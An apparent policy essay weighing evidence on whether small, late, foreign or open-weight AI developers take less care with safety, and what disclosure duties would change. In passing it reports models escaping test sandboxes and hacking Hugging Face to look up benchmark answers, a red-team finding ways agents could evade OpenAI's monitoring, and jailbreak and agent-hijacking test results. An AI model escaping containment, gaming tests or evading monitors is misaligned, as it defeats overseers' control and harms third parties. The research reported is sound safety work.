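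A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, each team chooses

*s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1),

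up to the maximum of 1. With five teams and *e* = 1, the denominator is 5, so a team with a capability of 4 chooses a safety level of 0.8 and a team with a capability of 2 chooses 0.4. Weaker teams take less care, as the critics of frontier rules would expect. But they don't cut safety by enough to overtake anyone. The most capable team always wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so in this version the laggards' carelessness never does any harm.

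The result changes if every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage over the second team. To overtake a leader whose safety level is *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

*s* = Δ / *e*.

With *e* = 1 and an advantage of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, because the second team would find it worthwhile to race if the leader took any more care. The leader takes full precautions only if its advantage is at least as large as *e*. In this version, the danger comes from a leader with a close rival, and a regulator that watched only the laggards would miss it.

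Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk of disaster when enmity between teams is high. With five teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 4, the paper's formulas give a 20% risk of disaster if no team knows even its own capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 45% if all capabilities are public. When enmity is lower, making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

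Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two rival states developing a technology. Each state's technical knowledge rises at random through three levels, and at the third the technology is safe. At any time, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A disaster harms both states and is worse for each than losing.

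A laggard that is far behind gives up, since even reckless deployment would be unlikely to win. One that is only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up. The danger comes from a laggard that badly wants to stop its rival from winning and has a fair chance of success with its existing technology. In one of the paper's examples, a state has an 11% chance of causing a disaster if it deploys the best version it can build, compared with 1% if it deploys a version one level below. The laggard has no lower version to fall back on, so it accepts the 11% risk. If it catches up, both states use the better-understood version and the risk falls.

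The leader may also take more risk in this situation because, as Stafford and colleagues point out, winning quickly prevents the laggard from causing a disaster that would hurt both. They also find that making a dangerous technology a little safer can backfire, because it may persuade states to deploy it when they otherwise would not have.

Neither model describes a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model well. Such a company isn't trying to be the first to build a decisive technology, and in the second model a competitor that far behind would drop out of the race. Both models fit strong challengers such as xAI, DeepSeek or Moonshot much better. Both models also end once somebody wins, but much of the worry about laggards concerns what happens after several developers have acquired the same dangerous ability.

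A startup may take less care because it has no safety staff or assumes that the upstream developer has already done the testing. But if it sells to banks or hospitals, its customers may ask for evidence of safety before they buy. We can't tell from theory which of these pressures is stronger.

### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest comparison of what developers disclose. For the 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items, on topics including training data, computing power, risk testing and how people use the model. Each company's score is the number of items it satisfies.

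| Company | Score out of 100 | Who prepared the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Stanford team |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Stanford team |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Stanford team |
| Mistral | 18 | Stanford team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Stanford team |
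| xAI | 14 | Stanford team |

The two small developers that sell to businesses, Writer and AI21 Labs, score 69 on average, while Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI average 34. IBM, which is rich but well behind the frontier, scores highest. Among these companies, then, those with fewer resources or less capable models are not more secretive. Selling to businesses looks like a better predictor of openness, perhaps because corporate customers ask questions that the general public does not.

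The method probably exaggerates some of these differences. Companies that prepared their own reports average 54, while those whose reports the Stanford team prepared average 25. Open companies may be more willing to take part, but companies that take part can also supply facts that outsiders cannot find. Many of the items concern data and business practice, so a high score is limited evidence that a model is safe.

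The Future of Life Institute's index measures safety practice more directly, and both xAI and DeepSeek failed it. But it covers only nine prominent model developers, so it doesn't show whether a typical startup is lax.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, comes closer to covering the downstream companies that critics have in mind, because many of its 30 AI agents run on another company's model. The researchers collected public information about each agent and invited its developer to respond. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, and those four came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

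The critics' best survey evidence is that companies that train frontier models disclosed more than companies that build products on top of them. But the second group includes large, established software companies such as Microsoft, which could easily afford to test an agent and publish the results.

### Model cards and training-data summaries

Fine-tuners and hobbyists mostly document their work on Hugging Face, where each model can have a descriptive page called a model card. Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 of these cards in 2024. Developers usually filled in the training section but often left out the limitations and evaluation sections, where a user would look for safety problems.

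In 2025 Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that derivative models tended to have shorter model cards than their parents, with more template and automatically generated text. Some of this is harmless, since a person who compresses a model to fit on a laptop may have little to add, and hardly anyone downloads most of these models. But fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and users can't tell from a card copied from a template whether that has happened.

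The EU's requirement to publish a summary of training data, which the Commission could not enforce for the first year, is a better guide to how developers respond to a legal duty. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded the five summaries they found and reviewed. Four passed, including Hugging Face's summary for its SmolLM model. The summary for Apertus, from a Swiss research initiative, received top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

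By March 2026 OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no such summary. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, some leading companies included a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, far less than the official template requires. Five summaries are a tiny sample, and the teams that published early were probably the most committed to openness. Still, small research teams managed a task that three of the richest developers had not done, so lack of money is no excuse for those three.

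A training-data summary matters more to copyright holders and privacy regulators than to someone worried about biological weapons, for whom safety frameworks are more relevant. Well-known companies have left gaps in these too. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that Mistral had published only a framework for filtering users' inputs, with no further testing of capabilities. Meta had a much fuller framework, but released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against it. Meta had not committed in the framework to publishing one.

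Chinese developers have published particularly few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results available by the day of release. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

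That count treats every release alike, so a minor variant of an old model weighs as much as a new flagship. It also lacks an American comparison group. But well over nine of the 857 must be flagship models, so even on a generous reading these companies have often released important models without public safety results. Several of the nine are among China's largest technology companies, so lack of money is again an unlikely explanation.

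### What government testers found

Surveys of documents can't show whether a model's safeguards work. Government evaluators have tested some of the leading Chinese models, and the results vary more than the companies' disclosure does.

The worst results came in September 2025, when CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI tested them with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

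CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the attacker's instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated office, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

CAISI presented these results in openly partisan terms. Its announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates", and the government had directed the centre to study the risks of "adversary" systems. This is a reason to want the results replicated, but the difference between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as presentation.

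Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did considerably better in July 2026. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. The centre then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, with or without a jailbreak.

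The model's safeguards were more reliable against openly criminal questions, but failed when a request lacked an obviously malicious purpose. It refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks from known software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. This weakness helps to explain SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber tasks it received.

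Similarly, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't stop it from attempting attacks. UK AISI and CAISI tested only its cyber abilities, not its behaviour on biology or its resistance to hijacking.

Such tests are too infrequent to replace disclosure by developers. A former American diplomat writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the government then kept the results internal for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do. The assessment of Kimi K3 appeared within about a week of the model's release, before the date Moonshot had promised to release the weights. No comparable programme tests the thousands of derivative models.

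### Kimi K3.1 Pro

At least one later developer has taken a safety precaution with its model. In October 2026, before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data. The company said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

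Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The cuts therefore reduced the new model's gain over Kimi K3 by about a sixth, from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7.

Moonshot looks better when Kimi K3.1 Pro is compared with other open-weight models. Moonshot gave DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash a score of 85.7% on the same test, and the cuts put Kimi K3.1 Pro behind that model when it would otherwise have been ahead. By this measure, Moonshot kept its promise not to add to what attackers can already download, although it set both the test and the standard.

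Nobody outside Moonshot can fully check the claim, because the 90.5% came from a version it did not release. Users may also be able to restore some of the missing skill by fine-tuning the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed. This should take more work than removing refusals, because the training has to add a skill rather than expose one the model already has.

The company disclosed much less about other risks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the announcement as a launch post rather than a technical report. It consisted mostly of benchmark gains, with one unusually frank section on exploits. Constantin reports one other safety-related figure, the share of false claims on Moonshot's own stress test, which fell from 23.4% for Kimi K3 to 8.3%.

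A reader could not learn from either figure whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, or how it behaves when nobody is watching. The second question was already a concern for this family of models. Constantin recalls that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

Moonshot deserves credit for giving up some capability to reduce one risk and for publishing what it gave up. A critic could fairly reply that the company chose the one risk that had just brought it scrutiny and said far less about the rest. Both judgments are compatible with the facts, so neither "careful" nor "lax" describes the company well. Its announcement doesn't give outsiders enough information to judge its precautions against several other risks.

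### Failures at rich developers

Some of the richest developers also have poor safety practices, which suggests that being small or late is not the main cause. xAI is the clearest example. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI blamed a change, live for 16 hours, to the code around the model. A day after the posts, it released Grok 4 without a safety report, and it did not publish a model card until August.

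Developers with much better reputations have also had problems. In October 2026 METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing, with deep access, how OpenAI monitored the AI agents working inside the company. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began.

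OpenAI has since said that it monitors every such run for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. The gaps in monitoring were serious because an agent that escaped it could do damage before anyone noticed. The public knows about them only because OpenAI gave outsiders access and METR published the result. A laggard with no monitoring would generate no such report, so a simple count of known failures would make it look safer than OpenAI. Any comparison based on public incidents is biased in this way against companies that allow scrutiny.

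The bias can't explain everything, since some failures become public without the company's help. In July 2026 a hack of Hugging Face involved OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) argues from this episode that closed models are not inherently safer. One incident can't establish how closed and open models compare in general, but it shows that a leading developer with strong safeguards on its public products can still have a dangerous accident.

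### Size, rank, country and openness

Small, late, foreign and open-weight developers would call for different laws, but critics of frontier rules often treat them as one group. The four properties are separate but overlap heavily among the companies studied so far. Most of the followers with weak test results are Chinese and publish their weights, while most of the American models used for comparison are closed and more capable. With only nine or 13 companies in an index, no statistical method could reliably separate four overlapping causes, so individual comparisons are more helpful.

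Size has the weakest support as a predictor of poor disclosure. Writer and AI21 Labs disclosed about twice as much as the average frontier lab, and the teams behind SmolLM and Apertus met a legal duty that much larger companies had not. The main evidence that smaller developers disclose less comes from model cards for derivative models and the AI Agent Index, but the index also covers big companies. Size is also hard to define for these developers. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million according to CAISI, which would put it well below California's $500 million revenue threshold, yet investors valued it at $65 billion in July 2026.

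A less capable model could be less secure even if its developer worked just as hard on security. To resist hijacking, a model has to distinguish its user's instructions from an attacker's, which depends partly on capability. GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models that CAISI tested. This would be a reason to test laggards' models closely, but not a sign that their developers are lax. High-ranking developers aren't necessarily careful either, as xAI's record shows.

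A developer's country is an unclear guide to how much it discloses. On Stanford's index, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, about the same as Meta and better than xAI or the French company Mistral. National rules may still affect where developers put their effort. According to Özcan and colleagues, China's 2023 rules for generative AI deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and pay less attention to the dangers of advanced models. A company can do a great deal of work to satisfy such rules and still have few results on cyberattacks or biology to report.

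Openness explains part of the gap in safeguards almost by definition. UK AISI notes that once a developer publishes its weights, it can never again block users or improve the safeguards. An open-weight developer may therefore score badly on measures of safeguards because of how it released the model, however careful it was beforehand.

CAISI's method shows how much this can affect a result. It tested the safeguards of the American models as the public receives them, including any separate filters the developers had set up. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use in its own service. This was the right way to measure what a criminal with a copy could do, but it is a poor way to compare how hard the two sets of developers tried.

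An American open-weight model would make a better comparison with the Chinese ones. If Amazon's Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro were both downloaded and put through the same safety tests, openness could not explain a large difference in their results. Until someone publishes such a comparison, openness and capability together could account for much of the apparent difference between countries.

### When silence is evidence of carelessness

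Most of the evidence on laggards concerns what they publish, but a company may do safety work and disclose little about it. Z.ai, for example, had reported no results of its own on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. Yet the model resisted every known hijacking attack that CAISI tried, which suggests that the company had done some work to prevent them.

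Conversely, a company may publish a detailed framework and fail to follow it, or follow it and still overlook something, as OpenAI did with its training runs. Özcan and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot verify whether a company has carried out its framework or whether the framework works.

How much silence reveals depends on how often careful developers publish. Suppose that half of all developers are careful and half are careless, and that the careless ones never publish safety results. If careful developers publish half of the time, the chance that a silent developer is careless is

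0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 67%.

If careful developers publish only 5% of the time, the chance is about 51%, barely higher than before anyone checked. These numbers are invented, but the second case resembles the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted, where 813 of 857 models came with no safety disclosure. When disclosure is that rare, its absence is weak evidence about any one model. China Economic Review also notes that the companies may have tested their models privately.

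A company's failure to publish is more informative when it had promised to publish or was legally required to. Meta's failure to publicly assess its models against its own framework is weak evidence of carelessness, because the framework never committed it to do so. The missing training-data summaries are stronger evidence about OpenAI, Google and xAI, because the law already required them. But these companies may have omitted the summaries because of a legal calculation about enforcement and trade secrets, and the omission is little evidence of how carefully they test for dangerous capabilities.

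The available studies are therefore fairly good evidence that some capable followers, especially those that publish their weights, release models with inadequate safeguards against misuse. They are much weaker evidence that startups are careless. Hardly anyone has tested the models of ordinary small companies, apart from the fine-tuning experiments on medical chatbots and similar products, and those experiments mostly found mistakes that a conscientious developer could make.

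## What a disclosure duty changes and what it costs a small company

A disclosure rule makes a model safer only if it changes what the developer does. That usually requires someone to read the developer's report, notice a problem and be able to act on it, such as by buying from a competitor or going to court. A developer that expects this has a reason to take more care beforehand.

The size of that reason depends on the reader. Suppose a reader notices a lapse with probability *r* and acts on it with probability *a*, and the action costs the developer *L*. A precaution then pays for itself if it costs less than

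*r* × *a* × *L*.

If *L* is $1 million, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, and *a* is one in five, a famous lab where half of all lapses come to light should be willing to spend up to $100,000 to avoid one. An obscure startup where only one lapse in a hundred comes to light should be willing to spend only $2,000. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows why extending a law to small developers may change little if nobody reads their reports.

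A disclosure duty can also be useful when no outsider reads the disclosure, if it makes the developer measure something. The team behind a medical chatbot may not know that fine-tuning has weakened the chatbot's refusals. Requiring a test result, rather than only a description of the company's approach to safety, would make the team find out.

### Who would read a small developer's report

Regulators can demand documents and seek penalties, but California's law requires no routine checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. All of these are more likely to concern a well-known company. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)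 describes a formal investigation of one incident at OpenAI, alongside general monitoring of the industry. The Attorney General's office probably wouldn't read the documents of a startup with 12 employees until the startup had caused visible harm.

Business customers probably read a small developer's safety reports more closely than anyone else does, and losing one customer would hurt a startup that has only five. Few consumers will compare safety reports before installing an app.

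Watchdogs and researchers mostly follow the best-known AI companies. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, tracks when major AI companies change their safety policies or may have breached them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compiles every public version of the safety frameworks of the 12 developers that had published one since a 2024 summit in Seoul. Academics do test small derivative models, but usually as examples of a type, so any one company making them can expect to escape attention.

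Insurers could in principle fill some of this gap. A small company can't absorb a large claim the way a technology giant can, so it needs insurance more, and an insurer could ask for test results before setting the premium. This would help only with harms that the policy covers and that someone can trace to the company.

Courts usually act after something has gone wrong. California's Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive business practices and has no compute threshold, so it applies to small developers too. When a small developer publishes a claim about safety, a plaintiff has something definite to compare with its conduct. The state can seek only $2,500 per violation under that law, but a court can also order a company to change its practices.

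### When companies disclose without a law

If buyers care about safety, careful developers may publish their results voluntarily. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why in separate papers in 1981. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The company knows the quality and can prove it at no cost, but can't lie about it, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

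If every company stays silent, buyers value each product at the average, 50. Any company whose quality is above 50 then gains by disclosing it. Once those companies disclose, the average among the silent ones falls to 25, so companies above 25 disclose as well. This continues until only the very worst companies have nothing to gain by disclosing. Buyers correctly treat silence as a sign of low quality, so a legal duty to disclose would add almost nothing.

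Robert Verrecchia changed the result in 1983 by adding a cost of disclosing, *c*. If all companies below some quality *t* stay silent, buyers value them at their average, *t*/2. A company exactly at *t* must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

| Cost of disclosing | Companies that stay silent | Value buyers give a silent company |
|---|---|---|
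| 0 | None | – |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Those below 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 |

Suppose proving quality costs a large developer 10 and a startup 30, relative to what each one's product could earn. The worst fifth of large developers and the worst three-fifths of startups then stay silent. A startup with a quality of 55 would be left with 25 after proving it, but gets 30 by staying silent, so buyers can't tell it apart from a startup with a quality of 5. This cost difference is a better argument for a mandate on laggards than the claim that they are careless, since it holds even if small and large companies are equally careful.

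A mandate would also give companies a reason to improve. If a startup at 20 doesn't disclose, it has no reason to spend 5 to reach 40, because buyers value it at 30 either way. If it had to disclose, spending that 5 would raise the value buyers place on it by 20.

But with the same numbers, a mandate can be expensive. The silent startups are worth 30 on average, and disclosing their quality doesn't raise that average. If disclosure costs each of them 30, the mandate uses up their entire average value, and an improvement with a net value of 15 doesn't make up for that. Reducing the cost of disclosure would be a better policy. If a standard form cut it from 30 to 10, the share of startups that stay silent would fall from 60% to 20% without a mandate.

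Both models assume buyers reward safety, but this assumption fails for many of the dangers that worry critics of frontier rules. The victim of a cyberattack isn't a customer of the company whose model the attacker used. A developer that gives its model away may have no paying customers. And if customers ignore safety, a good score earns a company nothing, so it has no reason to publish one, even if publishing is free.

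Customers who ignore safety will ignore a compulsory report too, so a mandate solves this problem only if some other reader, such as a regulator or a court, acts on the report. The economic case for making small developers disclose is therefore fairly good for products whose buyers bear the risk, such as medical chatbots sold to clinics, and much weaker for models that strangers could misuse against other people.

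Others can also use disclosed information against the company. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally break a training-data disclosure law, because obeying it could expose the developer to more serious copyright or privacy claims.

### What compliance costs

In *AI Model Facts*, written for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, Perault argues for sparing them. A company that faces penalties for errors has to collect information and have lawyers check it. A large company already employs those lawyers, but a startup may have none. A different form for each state would multiply the work.

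OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, while lobbying for fewer state requirements. But by August 2026 it was asking California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warning that such rules could become a "moat" around established companies. Kimura also thinks the protections may be necessary. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

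None of them estimates what compliance would cost a small company. The best-known official estimate is for a heavier duty in Europe, the quality management system that the EU planned to require for high-risk AI. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that building such a system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,400 a year. The set-up cost would be roughly 10% to 16% of annual revenue for a company with sales of €2 million, and less than 0.1% for one with sales of €500 million.

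A disclosure duty should cost much less than that, but it would also take a larger share of a small company's budget if every company must do the same work. The cost also depends on what the law requires. A company can copy a release date onto a web page in minutes, but it needs specialists to credibly assess whether a model could help build a biological weapon, and few startups employ them.

### A short label or a revenue exemption

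Perault proposes a short fact sheet called "AI Model Facts". It would give the model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, the location of the company's headquarters and links to its terms of service. It might also include scores on well-established benchmarks. Only the developer of a base model would have to publish it, because a startup that fine-tunes the model can't know how the original developer trained it.

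Such a label would cost little, but readers would learn almost nothing from it about danger. California already requires a very similar document from frontier developers below the revenue threshold. A clinic reading either one would not have learned that its chatbot would now explain how to make illegal drugs.

Perault's reason for exempting fine-tuners is also only partly right. A fine-tuner doesn't know how the base model was made, but it is often the only company that knows how the model has changed since. Perault accepts that a law could require downstream developers to disclose facts they do know, including benchmark scores for their own models, and a score on a standard safety test would be one such fact.

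Requiring test scores is probably safer legally than requiring essays about risk. American courts generally allow the government to compel commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Perault cites two decisions by a federal appeals court against California laws, one on child-safety assessments and the other on reports about content moderation. Both laws required companies to express opinions on contested subjects. Perault thinks a duty to speculate about future AI risks would fail for the same reason. The share of harmful requests that a model refused in a named test is much closer to a plain fact.

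Chilson's *More on SB 53* criticizes the revenue exemption, the other way of sparing small companies. A model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it", Chilson argues, so a law about dangerous capabilities shouldn't depend on sales. He adds that a company just below a revenue threshold may avoid expanding. The threshold also counts revenue unrelated to AI. About 9,100 American companies, including retailers and banks, had sales above $500 million in 2024, and any of them that trained a frontier model would take on the full duties at once.

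Chilson opposes extending the duties to startups because he thinks the duties cost more than they are worth for companies of every size. He also accepts the practical case for the exemption, which lets new companies attempt very large training runs without first building a compliance department.

His objection is persuasive against exempting a well-funded startup that trains a frontier model, but less so against exempting a company that fine-tunes a small one. The second company has few resources, and its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe unless the original model could.

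### Evidence from financial disclosure

American accounting law provides a long-running test of small-company exemptions. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of public companies to assess their company's controls against accounting errors and fraud, and requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. Regulators repeatedly delayed these duties for companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted those companies from the auditor's check.

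In a 2010 paper, Peter Iliev compared companies on either side of the $75 million line. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as legislators had intended. But compliance was expensive, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. This supports the argument for an exemption, at least from the investors' point of view.

The exemption also had drawbacks. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that some companies below the threshold tried to stay there, for example by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders, which is the distortion Chilson warns about. In 2017 Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that the exemption had saved small companies several hundred million dollars in audit fees, but that exempt companies lost more than this in later earnings because some failed to report weak controls and didn't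 fix them.

These findings apply to AI only loosely. A young AI lab whose sales are multiplying every year is unlikely to limit them to avoid writing a safety framework. Financial auditors also work with detailed accounting standards and have a large audience of investors. AI developers mostly write their own standards, as Gallagher complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, and the people at risk often have no stake in the company. Both differences suggest that compulsory AI disclosure would bring smaller benefits than compulsory financial disclosure, unless there is first agreement on what companies should measure.

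The last of these studies is still a useful warning. If a company isn't required to look for a problem, the problem can cost more than the check that would have found it, and the company itself may pay much of that cost.

### The first year of SB 53

California's law has been in force for 11 months. Ziosi and colleagues describe its approach as "trust but verify". The state trusts frontier companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies are supposed to check the companies' claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

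Leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily before California's mandate, but the mandate probably made the documents longer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that these frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. The EU's rules arrived at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to California's.

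More importantly, SB 53 added a legal requirement that large developers follow the frameworks they publish. In May OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI then released models at least three times without publishing any tiers. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied. It did assess the models under an older framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't assess loss of control.

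Before 2026, an outsider with this complaint could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise, but the same lapse may now be a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million. Vague wording can still protect a company. When the Midas Project made a similar allegation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI replied that the relevant passage was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

Companies also have a reason to promise less when their promises are legally binding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, notes that Anthropic complied with SB 53 by writing a second, thinner document instead of using its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. The second document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding precautions to them. The detailed policy remained voluntary, and in February 2026 Anthropic removed the policy's central commitment to pause development if the company couldn't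 meet its own safety thresholds.

Companies often weaken their voluntary commitments, and readers may not notice. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, developers did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and they did not mention 30% even vaguely. They failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu reviewed much of it alone, so the exact percentages need some caution. Some of the revisions came before SB 53 took effect and others after.

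SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework. Zhu argues that this is the wrong requirement, because a company can explain why it revised a document without listing what it changed. In the sample, developers whose accounts listed more separate items left fewer changes unidentified. A list also takes less work to write than an essay, which makes it a better model for small companies.

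Incident reporting has been SB 53's clearest failure so far. In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to the broadcaster KQED. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the hack reportable under the law. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", and the details of the hack came from OpenAI and outside investigators, according to Mission Local.

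The case went much further on 16 November, when the Attorney General used older powers to sue OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public.

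OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet decided who is right. But if the two incident counts cover the same kind of incident, an investigator with a subpoena learned of about three times as many as the public did.

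The state may know more than it has published. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially, and the first anonymised summaries are not due until 2027. On the public evidence, outsiders gained firmer grounds for complaint about OpenAI in the first year but learned little about incidents that they would not have learned anyway. Even this result depended on a watchdog and an Attorney General who were already watching one of the world's most famous companies. Nobody would have compared a small developer's framework with its releases so closely.

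### The least a small developer could usefully disclose

A duty on small developers should therefore be cheap and should work even if hardly anyone reads the disclosures. That rules out requiring a full safety framework, which takes skilled staff to write, because a company can meet that requirement with vague promises. It would be reasonable to require a startup that sells or publishes a modified model to name the original model and version, list its changes, and give an address for reporting problems. Frontier developers in California already have to provide such an address.

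The most useful addition would be results from a standard safety test of both models, which need not cost much. Running 1,200 prompts three times on each of two models, with answers of about 500 tokens, produces 3.6 million tokens, which would cost less than $4 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Grading the answers and checking the results would cost more, but would probably take days rather than months.

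Someone other than the developer would have to choose the test and keep it up to date, or companies would pick the one on which they score best. A good score for refusing harmful requests would be weak evidence that a very capable open-weight model is safe, because users can remove the refusals. A well-funded follower such as Moonshot or Z.ai should therefore have to report what its models can do as well as what they refuse.

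For an ordinary startup, the main benefit would come from running the test at all, though a clinic choosing between two chatbots could also ask for the results. A company that had changed only its instructions to someone else's model would have no modified model to compare, but it could run the same test on its finished product.

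## Which developers a disclosure rule can reach

Even a cheap test requirement works only if officials can find the developer and give it a reason to comply. California can do both with a startup in San Francisco. It has much less power over a company in Beijing, and almost none over someone who uploads a modified model under a false name.

Officials can enforce a disclosure rule by taking a developer to court and collecting a penalty, or by blocking its access to something it wants, such as customers, hosting or computing power. Which method works depends on the kind of laggard.

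### From startups to anonymous uploaders

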